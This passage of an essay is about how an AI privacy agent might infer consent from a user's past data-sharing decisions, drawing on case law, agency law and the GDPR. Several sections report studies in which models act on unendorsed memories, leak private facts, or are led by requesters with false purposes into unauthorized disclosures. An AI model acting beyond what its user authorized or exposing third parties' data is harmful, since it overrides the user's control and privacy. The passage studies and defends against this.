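Personal characteristics are a poor substitute for past decisions. Wu and colleagues' assistant was right 66.9 percent of the time when it knew a user's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and privacy concerns but none of their decisions. Sharing everything would have been right slightly more often, but it would have released all the data that people wanted to withhold, whereas the assistant released 31 percent of it. *PrivacySIM* gave nine leading models people's demographics, past experiences and stated attitudes to privacy, and the best model matched 40.4 percent of those people's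 answers. Some of the questions had four possible answers, so this is better than it looks. Stated attitudes alone were often not the best predictor, because what people said about privacy could differ from what they did.

Two studies suggest that a new user's time is better spent deciding a few realistic requests than describing their principles, although the studies used different data and models. With the user's answers from just one to four tasks, Wu and colleagues' assistant reached 77.7 percent. In the phone-permission study, participants spent a median of 8.3 minutes on their privacy statements, which improved GPT-4o's agreement with participants by only about 4 points. Zhan and colleagues' smart-home assistant did well after only two opening questions, but it copied similar people's decisions, which carries the risks described earlier.

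The rule for asking shows how an agent could become more independent as the record grows. The chance that a predicted yes is wrong falls as Wu and colleagues' assistant sees more of a user's decisions. For a phone number, with H_share at 10, this gives:

| What the assistant knows | Approvals that are wrong | Expected harm of sharing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past decisions | 17.0% | 1.70 | ask |
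| Decisions from 1 to 4 tasks | 12.4% | 1.24 | ask |
| Decisions from 4 to 16 tasks | 7.2% | 0.72 | share |

The agent should first ask about requests that come up often and on which people disagree. Wu and colleagues' participants were split almost evenly over sharing account credentials and employment details, so other people's answers are a poor guide to what a new user wants. Nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history, so the agent would learn little by asking about it.

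## How a record of approvals can be stretched or exploited

When an agent sends a restaurant the user's phone number without asking, its designer has to choose whether to store the agent's decision alongside the user's own decisions. Common law already settles the equivalent question for courts, because a ruling that extends an old precedent to a new kind of case usually becomes a precedent too, which later courts can extend again.

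### Small steps in case law

A series of short extensions can end far from where it started. Adam Rigoni calls this "legal creep" in a chapter of Endicott, Kristjánsson and Lewis's *Philosophical Foundations of Precedent* (2023), though it is more familiar as a slippery slope. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines that term broadly, as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. This can happen even when there is a sensible place to draw the line between the two decisions, because the people who decide later may not draw it there.

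Precedent can be stretched through small changes, which get little scrutiny. Legal rules are vague at the edges, so judges in borderline cases can choose among several outcomes that most observers will accept. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes judges who defer to a colleague's draft because they can't debate every detail and have to keep working together. A judge who finds that earlier courts imposed liability in four similar situations, A to D, may quickly conclude that everything in between is covered too, but would look much harder at a lone ruling about a very different situation. Judges who have just broadened a rule also tend to describe it as always having been that broad. The law can therefore move from A to D in small steps even if nobody would have made the whole change at once.

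In the model in *Analogical Persuasion* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2020), a chain of analogies can persuade even a fully rational judge, but courts have some protection. The opposing party has a reason to object at every step and can warn the court about steps that haven't happened yet. *Precedent Slippery Slopes* (Stevens, 2023) argues that such warnings are strong arguments where precedent is involved, though people often dismiss them as fallacies. Published reasons let a later court compare the newest ruling with the first one. A higher court can overrule a decision, and a legislature can change the law.

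These checks work better against large extensions than small ones, because the deference that lets a small extension through also makes the rest of the court less willing to rehear the case. But an agent that extends a user's approval faces none of these checks, and the user may never learn of the extension.

### When the agent's inferences become precedents

If a designer let ARIEL store its inferred approvals as if they were the user's, its one-field limit would apply to each step but not to the whole chain:

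1. The user lets a grocery service have their full address to deliver an order.
2. From 1, the agent infers that the grocery service may have the postcode to deliver an order.
3. From 2, it infers that the user's pharmacy, which the user trusts more, may have the postcode to deliver an order.
4. From 3, it infers that the pharmacy may have the postcode to deliver an order if it deletes the postcode afterwards.

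The last request differs from the user's decision in three fields. ARIEL as designed would have asked the user at step 3.

Still, this chain can only go so far. If x₀ is the level of a field in the request the user approved and xₙ is its level after n steps, then:

xₙ ≤ xₙ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ x₀

However long the chain gets, it never reaches data more sensitive than the address, a recipient less trusted than the grocery service, or a worse purpose or condition. If the orderings are right, the user would have agreed to the fourth request anyway.

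That guarantee depends on the orderings being both correct and fixed. If each of the three rankings used in the chain has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The orderings might also change, because ARIEL builds them from the record. Suppose ARIEL guessed that the user trusts housemates as much as close friends. If it then rebuilt the orderings from a record that included its own inferences, it would count that guess as evidence.

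Similarity has no comparable limit, because a similarity score has no direction. A request can resemble an approved one while being slightly worse for the user, and the next can be slightly worse again. Take the smart-home assistant described earlier, which gives recipient a weight of 0.5, data type 0.3 and everything else 0.2, and copies an answer if the score is at least 0.6. Suppose an agent used these numbers and stored each inferred approval:

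1. The user lets a restaurant have their phone number to confirm a booking.
2. A hotel wants the number to confirm a booking. Hotels and restaurants match by 0.6, so the score against request 1 is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8.
3. A travel agency wants the number to confirm a booking. Travel agencies and hotels also match by 0.6, so the score against request 2 is 0.8.
4. A travel insurer wants the number to insure the trip. The recipients match by 0.6 and the purposes by 0.5, so the score against request 3 is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7.
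5. The insurer wants the user's blood test results to insure the trip. Phone numbers and blood tests don't match at all, so the score against request 4 is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Every score is above the threshold, so the agent sends the blood test results to the insurer. If restaurants and insurers have nothing in common, the fifth request scores only 0.1 against the one decision the user made.

The matches are invented, but the agent would allow the last step whatever they were, because with these weights changing the data type alone cannot bring the score below 0.7. An agent that never stored its inferences would make the same mistake if the user had personally approved giving the insurer a phone number.

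*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes in law and policy, describes them as slopes of arguments, in which one justified action makes the next more likely without entailing it. The similarity chain is a slope of this kind, but the chain with fixed, correct orderings is not, because each of its steps entails the next.

### Keeping the agent's decisions apart from the user's

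The simplest defence is to label each stored decision as the user's or the agent's, but memory systems often lose that information. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this loss with pairs of conversation histories containing the same claim. The user stated the claim in one history, while in the other it came from a source the user had never endorsed, such as an assistant's suggestion that the user never took up. Seven language models then condensed the histories into memories, each using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

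In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models presented some unendorsed claims as facts, preferences or decisions of the user. On average, this happened to 17.8 percent of the unendorsed claims. The models dropped 74.0 percent and kept 8.2 percent with their unendorsed status intact. About two thirds of the claims that survived therefore gained authority they should not have had.

When models had such a memory and a task that called for it, they took the unauthorised action 50.3 percent of the time. They took it about as often, 49.4 percent of the time, when the same memory came from a user who had authorised the action. Naming the source in the text of the memory reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5 percent. A separate label stating what the memory could authorise reduced them to 5.8 percent, and authorised actions became slightly more common. In a test of the whole process, in which a language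 model helped assign the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and successes on authorised tasks went from 139 to 140. The tasks came from airlines, shops and phone companies and were not about sharing personal data, but a designer of a disclosure agent faces the same problem.

With such labels, an agent can keep its inferences for the user to inspect without reasoning from them. It compares each new request only with the user's own decisions, so no chain of inference is longer than one step. Each inferred entry should also point to the decision it came from, so both stop applying if the user changes their mind. The agent should leave its own entries out of any vote, so they can't outnumber a later refusal.

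Labels don't help when the agent's guess enters the record through the user's own words. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from US census data, who talked to a support agent over 80 sessions. When the agent could consult its memory, 38.1 percent of its replies mentioned a detail about the user that came only from an earlier session, often taking it for granted. Users confirmed these details or let them pass, and the agent's session summary recorded them again, sometimes including guesses that nobody had confirmed.

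The effect compounded, since removing the agent's mentions of an attribute reduced later disclosure of it about twice as much as the effect on the user's next message would predict. The most effective intervention was an instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes, or ask the user to confirm them, unless the user had raised them. It reduced what a model could infer from the record to about the level of an agent without memory, while keeping most of the benefit of memory. The users were simulated, although a pilot with eight people found effects in the same direction. This is a reason for a disclosure agent to ask "May the hotel have your number?" rather than "I'll give the hotel your number as usual, all right?"

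### Harmless disclosures that add up

Even a record containing only the user's own considered answers can lead to a disclosure they would have refused. Suppose an online shop that doesn't know the user's name asks for a postcode to check whether it delivers there, a date of birth to offer a birthday discount, and the user's sex to recommend clothes. The user would agree to each request. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that these three facts together, using five-digit ZIP codes, were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. Philippe Golle repeated the estimate in 2006 with data from the 2000 census and got 63 percent.

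A postcode, sex and birth date are often enough to identify one person. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If 10,000 people live in a postcode area and are spread evenly over the combinations, each person shares theirs with an average of 0.17 others, and about 84 percent share it with nobody. With 30,000 residents, about 60 percent are still unique. Anyone with a list of names, postcodes, sexes and birth dates can then identify the shop's customer.

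An earlier disclosure can make a later one more revealing, so the agent has to consider what the recipient already has. An agent that judges one request at a time will miss this effect. The limit on chains doesn't help, because it applies to each field of each request separately. Volokh gives a similar example from law, where a gun register doesn't take anyone's gun but makes later confiscation easier, because the government then knows which houses to search.

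*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents put such pieces together on their own. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When later asked for something as ordinary as a packing list, the agent may state that the user has an appointment on that date for counselling at that clinic.

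In each of 288 invented cases, no single session revealed the secret and the later task didn't need it. A small language model was told not to volunteer private facts but disclosed the full secret in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of the cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used. It did so in 22.9 percent when it had the complete conversations and in none when it had no history.

Small risks also accumulate over many tasks. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, gave models a memory of about 147 facts about an invented person and had them write messages to recipients such as landlords and employers. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1 percent of the facts somewhere it shouldn't have. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6 percent, and running each task five times raised it to 25.1 percent, because the model leaked different facts on different tries. If a fact has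 a chance p of leaking in each task, its chance of leaking at least once in n tasks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.25 percent chance of disclosing something it shouldn't on each task, independently of the others, it has a 9.5 percent chance of doing so at least once in 40 tasks. Newer models may have a lower chance per task, but agents will carry out far more than 40 tasks. More capable assistants aren't automatically less likely to disclose too much. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model for helpfulness may make it volunteer details, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

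The natural defence is for the agent to keep a list of what each recipient has received. When the shop asks for the user's sex, the agent treats the request as one for the postcode, date of birth and sex together. No past approval covers that combination, so the *a fortiori* rule no longer settles the request and the agent asks the user. Applied strictly, this check would make the agent ask about nearly every new item for a familiar recipient. The agent should probably reserve it for combinations known to identify people and for sensitive subjects such as health.

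The agent can also send less precise data. If the shop gets only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations instead of 58,400, and about 60 of the 10,000 residents match the user.

A limit on disclosures has to apply from the start. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked disclosures in multi-agent systems over exchanges of up to 20 turns. Of 311 first-time disclosures in one group of tests, 188 came between the first turn and the third. Keeping a separate ledger of disclosures for each recipient also fails if recipients pool their data. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes an adversary who collects a harmless fragment from each of several agents and combines them. An agent can count companies it knows are partners as a single recipient, but it won't know about every partnership.

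Yang and colleagues' comparison of defences shows that blunter limits can make an agent less useful. With one memory system, masking personal details before the model saw them reduced disclosure from 13.9 percent of cases to none, but task completion fell from 20.2 to 5.2 percent. A stronger privacy instruction reduced disclosure only to 13.2 percent. A second model that checked each answer against what the task permitted also ended disclosure, and completion rose from 20.1 to 27.8 percent. Most of that rise came from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details, so the filter didn't make the agent more capable in general. Still, checking an agent's answers before they are sent seems a better way to limit disclosure than hiding personal details from the agent.

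Refusals can also disclose information. Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users declined to discuss an attribute more often when the truth was sensitive, such as having no health insurance. After a refusal, the model's next guess leaned towards the sensitive answer, even when that answer was wrong. An agent that refuses only a recipient's awkward questions might give the same hint. It would do better to refuse a whole category of questions, regardless of the answer.

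### Requesters who want a yes

A lawyer describes a client's case so that it resembles the precedents that favor the client. A company that wants personal data has the same incentive to make its request resemble ones the user has approved. If it can describe a marketing request as part of a booking, the agent will compare the request with the restaurant approval instead of the marketing refusal. In court, the other side disputes the description and a trial can test it, but nothing checks a company's description if the agent takes it as given.

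Flemings and colleagues leave this problem to other parts of the system, which are supposed to authenticate requests. Their example is Google's app store, which verifies developers and lets users report problematic apps. They also point out that ARIEL receives only five short fields, which leaves less room for manipulation than free text would.

Authentication works well for one of those fields, because it can establish that the recipient really is the restaurant, but it can't establish what the restaurant will do with the number. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, cites studies of real third-party apps for language models that found that the apps' behaviour matched their stated policies poorly. User reports help only after some users have lost data, and only if those users can work out which company was responsible.

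The five fields don't solve the problem either. They leave little room for hidden instructions, but a false purpose still fits in the purpose field, and ARIEL treats a more relevant purpose as a stronger case for sharing. Identity can reasonably be left to another component, but the purpose needs its own check, and Flemings and colleagues don't say which component would do it.

Part of that check could come from the agent's own task. An agent booking a table knows roughly what the booking requires, so it can fill in the purpose itself and escalate any request for data that the task doesn't seem to need. The requester's promises, such as deleting the number or not using it for marketing, belong under conditions. Unless a contract, a law or a technical control backs a promise, the agent should ignore that promise when ranking the request.

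A requester can also obtain a wrongful approval by asking repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of a wrongful approval, five attempts have a 41 percent chance of at least one. GPT-5's varying answers to identical tasks suggest that repeated requests could have this effect even without bad intent. An agent should therefore treat a reworded request from the same recipient as the old request, and a refusal should stand until the user changes it or the facts change.

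### What the user should see

Flemings and colleagues suggest an interface that shows users which past requests ARIEL relied on and lets them intervene. Users, like judges, are likely to look less closely at small changes, so a screen that compared the travel insurer's first request with the travel agency's would make the insurer's request look routine. The agent should instead show each inferred approval next to the user's original decision and list everything the recipient has received so far.

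Users would be likely to tap through a long list as inattentively as they do constant prompts, so the agent should put the inferences furthest from the user's own decisions at the top. An inference becomes a real precedent once the user confirms it. Volokh suggests that people who worry about slippery slopes might adopt a presumption against even small changes in certain fields. A user could do the same for health data by telling the agent never to extend an approval there without asking.

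## Whether a person's past choices bind them or authorise an agent

A user's past decisions have theoretical authority for an agent when they are good evidence of what the user wants now. But the agent might also have to follow a decision simply because the user made it. Legal philosophers call this practical authority, and precedents have it in common-law courts, where a ruling helps determine what the law is.

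In France, by contrast, the official view is that courts only apply the law and never make it. Judgments therefore don't mention earlier cases, although lawyers regularly cite them to the courts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French law of civil wrongs rests on five short articles of the Civil Code, and a judgment is flawed unless it cites at least one of them.

Whether a past decision is binding or only evidence matters when a later decision-maker thinks it was wrong. Suppose the user refuses to give a garage their phone number, and the agent is 90 percent sure that the refusal was a slip. If the refusal is only evidence, the agent can weigh it against everything else it knows and send the number. If the refusal has practical authority, the agent must withhold the number unless the user changes the answer.

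A user who says no presumably expects to be obeyed, so each answer should bind the agent on the request it answers. If someone else asks, such as a different garage, that answer is only evidence of what the user would want. An agent that treated every answer as only evidence could find many excuses to override its user. For example, in the phone-permission study by Groschupp and colleagues, people shown a model's reasons sided with it against their own first answer about half the time.

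### Why people are free to change their minds

People don't normally treat their own decisions as binding on themselves. Grant Lamond's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a past decision as a shortcut to the right answer, which a person abandons when they begin to doubt the decision. A company that orders stationery from a supplier at the start of the year hasn't set itself a precedent. The supplier may hope for another order but has no right to expect one. An exception is when somebody has relied on the earlier decision.

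Courts therefore need a reason to behave differently from individuals, and Lamond examines four. One is equal treatment, since it is unfair for one litigant to do worse than another in the same legal position. Even in court, this doesn't justify repeating mistakes, because someone who won a case they should have lost was lucky, and the next litigant has no claim to the same luck. The argument is stronger where the law could reasonably go either way. For example, if someone innocently buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the owner. Once a court has picked one solution, fairness favours keeping to it.

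A user who gives one restaurant their phone number and refuses another has wronged neither. Fairness is also irrelevant when a user who doesn't care whether a hotel gets their phone number or their email address happens to choose the phone number. The agent still has a practical reason to give that hotel the phone number again, because giving it the email address would leave it with both.

According to the argument from expectations, courts should follow precedent because people plan their lives around what courts have decided. Lamond finds this circular, because people are entitled to expect courts to follow precedent only if the courts already do so or have some other good reason to. An institution can announce that it will stop following its past decisions, or declare that a particular decision sets no precedent. Similarly, a restaurant that got the user's phone number last year has no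 right to the new one. A user can create a legitimate expectation by making a promise. If they tell their partner that they will always share their location while travelling, the partner can complain if it disappears without warning. But the obligation comes from the promise, and many past approvals in the agent's log would not create it.

Predictability is a better argument for following precedent. Judges make mistakes and disagree, so if each decided every case afresh, nobody could be sure what the law required. Following precedent lets people work out how a court is likely to rule, which can justify following even some wrong decisions. Lamond adds that predictability has to be weighed against how undesirable the law is, and that this may support a weaker doctrine of precedent than many common-law countries have.

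Users have little need to make their own choices predictable, but they need to be able to predict the agent. Someone who has shared their phone number with restaurants wants to know whether the agent will give it to a hotel while they are asleep. This favours rules that a user can follow, such as the *a fortiori* rule with orderings the user can see, over a similarity score with hidden weights. Designers also shouldn't let an update to the language model silently change the orderings, because the agent might then start sharing data it used to withhold even though the user has made no new decisions. Courts try to be predictable to everyone, but an agent should be predictable mainly to its user, because a company that can predict the agent's answers can word its requests to get approval.

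The remaining argument is that courts should be able to fill gaps in the law and improve it. Lamond points out that wanting to improve the law is a reason to let courts overrule precedents, but not a reason to make them follow precedents. A user can fill a gap or correct a bad rule at any time by telling the agent what to do. An agent that finds a gap can also ask the user, whereas a judge can't normally ask the legislature before deciding a case.

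So the only one of the four arguments with much force here is predictability, and it constrains the agent rather than the user.

### When one lapse leads to another

People sometimes treat their own choices as precedents, especially when trying to resist temptation. A dieter may refuse a dessert because eating it would mean the end of the diet. The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of willpower on this observation. A person who sees each choice as a test case for later ones has more at stake in every choice, and so more reason to resist.

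Some disclosures involve temptation too. Suppose a shop offers a discount in return for the user's email address. The discount is worth 5 to the user and the junk mail will cost them 8, but the mail comes later, and the user gives later effects only half their weight. Accepting today's offer is then worth:

5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1

The user accepts. But if the user thinks today about accepting a similar offer next month, both the discount and the mail are in the future, so the value is:

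0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5

The user would like to accept this offer and refuse all later ones. If accepting today means accepting next month as well, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it is better to refuse both. With ten more offers to come, refusing today becomes the better choice once accepting would raise the chance of accepting each later one by about 7 percentage points.

Ainslie was less clear about why one lapse should lead to another. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004) explain it in *Willpower and Personal Rules* with a model in which people don't know exactly how weak their willpower is and can't fully remember why they gave in before. They therefore judge their willpower by what they did, so a lapse makes them less confident that they can resist next time. If they remembered their motives perfectly, they would learn nothing new from the lapse itself.

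Excuses play the same role in this model as distinguishing a precedent does in court. A dieter who ate cake at a wedding can attribute the lapse to the occasion. People who can't tell whether their own excuses are honest may adopt rules that allow no exceptions, and Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. They also cite experiments in which about a quarter of people chose a luxury such as a massage over a cash prize of equal or greater value, explaining that they would have spent the cash on something sensible like rent.

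There is less evidence for the mechanism. When Bénabou and Tirole wrote, no study had directly tested whether people keep personal rules to protect their confidence in their own willpower. One experiment supported the closely related idea that people resist temptation because they fear that giving in once will lead them to give in again.

If the theory is right, an agent's log could strengthen the effect, because it records the user's lapses but not the motives behind them. In the model, people show more restraint when they are likely to be reminded of their lapses. A user who saw in the log that they had traded personal data for a discount twelve times might decide to stop, or might conclude that trying was pointless.

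None of this applies when a user gives a restaurant their phone number to hold a table. The user isn't resisting temptation, so changing their answer next time would not be backsliding. Even where temptation is involved, a personal rule has force because the user adopted it, and an agent can't infer from a few refusals that they did. A user who wants help can tell the agent to refuse every offer of a discount in exchange for data, and to wait a day before acting on any change to that instruction. But such help may have a drawback, since the model predicts that people who have lived under outside controls will later trust their own willpower less.

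### Judges who follow themselves

Some judges follow their own earlier views even when no court requires it. Re (2023), in *Personal Precedent at the Supreme Court*, calls this "personal precedent" and argues that it is largely inevitable and often beneficial, though the justices should limit how much of it they create. Re (2024), in *A Law Unto Oneself*, goes further, arguing that a judge's own rules are law for that judge if they are publicly known and the judge accepts them as reasons for a decision. In one Supreme Court hearing, the advocate Paul Clement told Justice Thomas he would not make a particular argument to him, and instead made one that fitted Thomas's own opinions.

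*Supreme Court Norms of Impersonality* criticises "self stare decisis", in which a justice who has dissented on an issue repeats the dissent whenever the issue comes up again. The article argues that a court should emphasise "we" over "I".

Judges have reasons to be consistent that most users lack. According to a University of Virginia notice about Re's work, justices try not to disavow their earlier views because they don't want to be seen as opportunists or hypocrites. Re also compares publicly known rules to promises, but usually only the agent sees a user's privacy decisions, and nobody prepares arguments around them. On Re's account, a principle that a judge just thought up on the way to court is not yet law, because litigants could not have known about it. Most people's views about who may have their phone number are roughly as new and as little known to others.

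The requirement that a judge accept a rule as a reason is more useful for an agent. A judge's breakfast might help predict a ruling, but Re does not count it as law because the judge would not offer it as a reason. Similarly, a model might correctly predict a user's next approval because the user approves more requests late at night. The user would hardly give the hour as a reason for sharing, so the agent shouldn't treat it as one, even if it makes predictions more accurate.

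Re's account fits best when a user has given the agent a rule, such as never sending health data to an employer, and wants to be held to it. If the user later approves an exception, the agent can point out the conflict before sending anything. It should still follow the user's final decision, since even a judge's personal precedents create only a presumption.

### Permission inferred from conduct

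A past choice that doesn't bind the user might still authorise the agent. Courts have long dealt with this question for human representatives, who act for a person called the principal in US law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules. It defines agency as a relationship between persons, so an AI system is not an agent in this legal sense, but the rules are a good guide to how much a past permission can justify.

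A representative has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to act. The principal can communicate this without words. In *Central Surety & Insurance v. O. & S. Wholesale Co* (1937), an Arkansas court accepted the rule that a principal who goes along with a series of acts indicates permission for similar ones in future, and an Iowa court later repeated it in *Fort Dodge Creamery v. Com. State Bank*. *Kansas Educational Ass'n, Etc. v. McMahan* describes acquiescence over time as perhaps the best indirect proof of authority.

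An isolated act is not enough to establish an agent's authority. In *Central Surety*, the Arkansas case, one side argued that an insurance representative had been issuing temporary cover for ten years with his superiors' consent, but the court found the evidence "far from" a series of acts. In *Brientnall v. Peters* (1934), a Pennsylvania lender admitted that "in some cases" she had accepted loan repayments collected by a man called Hetrick, but the court held that this did not prove he had authority to collect them. An old treatise reproduced in Chest of Books' *Extent Of Agent's Authority Part 5* adds that authority inferred from a principal's silent assent covers only acts of a similar nature. Courts therefore require more to infer authority from past acts than to follow precedent, where one ruling can be enough.

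In a 1990 Kentucky case, the principal changed its mind without telling its agent. According to LexPlug's *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan*, a church hired one of its members, Bill Hogan, to paint its interior. It had let him hire his brother Sam as a helper on earlier jobs. This time the elders had discussed using someone else, but they never told Bill, and one of them remarked that the other man would be hard to reach. Bill hired Sam, who later claimed workers' compensation.

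The court held that Bill had implied authority to hire him. According to Wiki Law School's summary, it reasoned that the church had allowed this before, nobody had told Bill this job was different, and he needed a helper to finish it. If the agent had automatically given the fourth restaurant the user's phone number, knowing nothing about the nuisance calls, it would have been in much the same position as Bill.

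The ruling made the church responsible for the hiring, but it doesn't show that the elders wanted Sam hired. Implied authority partly determines who bears the loss when a reasonable belief turns out to be wrong. An insurer can compensate an injured helper, but a medical result can't be taken back once a stranger knows it. An agent should therefore have stronger evidence before making a serious disclosure than a court would need in a case about a painter.

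Authority can also end without a clear instruction. Under the American Law Institute's rules, it ends when circumstances should lead the representative to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. News that a restaurant has leaked its customers' details could be enough to end it, even if the user hasn't withdrawn any approval.

The source of the representative's belief matters too. Open Casebook gives the example of an assistant who, because of a magazine article, buys the boss a $5 coffee and has the seller bill the boss. The assistant probably has no actual authority, because nothing the boss said or did prompted the purchase. An AI agent that shares data because most people would, or because similar users did, is in a similar position, since its belief doesn't come from anything the user said or did. ARIEL is an intermediate case, because it combines the user's own approvals with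 a language model's rankings. A reasonable person would infer that consent to share an address covers the postcode, but the inference that a user trusts housemates as much as close friends is much harder to defend.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need a past decision. Open Casebook quotes the rule that authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives. A user who asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant that requires a phone number has probably authorised the agent to give one. The same rule can commit the principal to more than they had in mind. The American Law Institute reports that a federal appeal court cited the rule when it held homeowners to contract terms printed on packages of roof shingles, which their roofers had ordered and opened. An agent that completes a booking might likewise accept terms about what the restaurant can do with the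 phone number.

The rules are stricter for confidential information. A representative must not use it or pass it on for their own purposes or a third party's unless the principal consents. Consent is valid only if the representative acted in good faith and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. It must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. If a user habitually approves giving restaurants their number to confirm bookings, an agent has a reasonable basis for doing it again, because it serves the user. But a general willingness to share isn't valid consent to give a restaurant the number for marketing, which serves the restaurant.

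Contract law also draws on past conduct. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, from the state's version of a commercial code used across the United States, defines a course of dealing as conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties. This conduct helps a court interpret what they say and do in a new transaction. A commentary on Trans-Lex stresses that it is relevant only if those parties have done similar business before. Twenty grocery deliveries might therefore show that "the usual order" includes sending the user's full address to that grocery service, but they would not show that a pharmacy may have it.

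Course of performance concerns repeated acts under a single contract. A party's silence about those acts counts as acceptance only if they knew what the other side was doing and had an opportunity to object. So if an agent sends data without telling the user, a year without complaints doesn't show that the user accepts the practice.

### Consent in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leaves less room for inferring consent. It requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under its recitals, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, and informed consent requires the person to know at least who will use the data and for what purposes.

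Even an accurate prediction does not meet the GDPR's definition of consent. If the agent infers that it may give a hotel the user's phone number because the user let a restaurant have it, the user has taken no action concerning the hotel and may never have heard of it. A standing instruction to give hotels the number for bookings comes closer, because it is an affirmative act with a stated purpose, but it doesn't identify the hotel. The GDPR has no general rule on whether an adult can consent through a representative, let alone through software, so it is unclear whether the agent's click would count as the user's consent.

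For many routine disclosures, it doesn't matter whether a person's past choices amount to legal consent. An organisation can use personal data without consent when it needs the data to carry out a contract with the person, or to take steps the person asked for before entering into one. A grocery service can use a customer's address to deliver an order on this basis. The agent's inference still has to be good enough for the user. Consent matters more when the service also wants to send offers, for which it will often need consent. An organisation that relies on consent to use health data needs the person's explicit consent, though a doctor treating a patient normally relies on a different legal ground.

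The GDPR also restricts what recipients can do after they get the data. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect data for specified purposes and can't go on to use it in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible when there is no fresh consent for it, the organisation must consider:

- the link between the old and new purposes
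- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data
- the possible consequences for the person
- any safeguards, such as encryption

This is a test of similarity written into law, and most of it resembles comparing the fields of two requests. The exception is the possible consequences, which none of the five fields covers. An agent could borrow this factor by asking what would happen to the user if the comparison were wrong.

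A person who has consented can withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. What the organisation did with the data before the withdrawal remains lawful. Withdrawal is therefore a better model of a user's change of mind than overruling, which in common law normally changes the law for the past as well as the future.

### Data about other people

An agent with access to a user's messages, calendar and contacts holds a lot of information about people who never chose to use the agent. A user who shares their contact list with an app can disclose hundreds of phone numbers with a single tap. The approval is evidence of what the user is willing to do with those numbers, but the people they belong to made no decision about sharing them.

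A court's ruling can govern people who had no part in the original case because the court has authority over everyone in its jurisdiction, but a user has no such authority over their friends. The user's preferences are also not a good substitute for a friend's, since Guo and colleagues found that two people judging the same disclosure did not agree much more often than they would by chance.

Data that seems to be about the user can also reveal something about a relative. Suppose a blood test shows that the user inherited a genetic variant from one parent, and the variant is found in 1 person in 500. Each of the user's full siblings then has about a 1 in 2 chance of carrying it, 250 times the usual chance. When the user approved sending blood test results to their doctor, they were making a decision about their own treatment. If the agent sent the same results to a family-history website,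 it could expose the siblings as well, and listing the user as the only data subject would hide that risk.

Some users have authority to decide for someone else, such as the parent of a young child or a person who holds power of attorney for an elderly relative. That authority comes from the law or from the relative who granted it. A parent doesn't gain it over an adult daughter by often sharing photographs of her.

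Under the GDPR, consent must come from the person the data is about. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not apply when a user passes a friend's number to another friend, but it does apply to a company that receives the number. In *Lindqvist*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2003 under an earlier law, a Swedish church volunteer had published a web page about her colleagues, which mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. The court held that publishing this to anyone on the internet was not a household activity, and that the foot injury was health data.

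Two justifications for precedent, legitimate expectations and equal treatment, have little force for the user's own data but matter more for information about other people. A friend who told the user about an illness in confidence can legitimately expect the agent not to repeat it. If the agent keeps one friend's illness private but mentions another's, the second friend can fairly complain of unequal treatment.

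General norms were a poor guide to what users would share about themselves, but they are a better starting point than the user's record when the data belongs to someone else, such as a friend. The friend's wishes are better still, so an agent that stores a phone number the friend gave "for emergencies" should store that condition with it. The user can stop the agent from sharing a friend's data by refusing, but the user's approval is only part of the permission the agent needs. When booking dinner for a group that includes someone with a nut allergy, the agent can often avoid this problem by telling the restaurant about the allergy without naming the guest.
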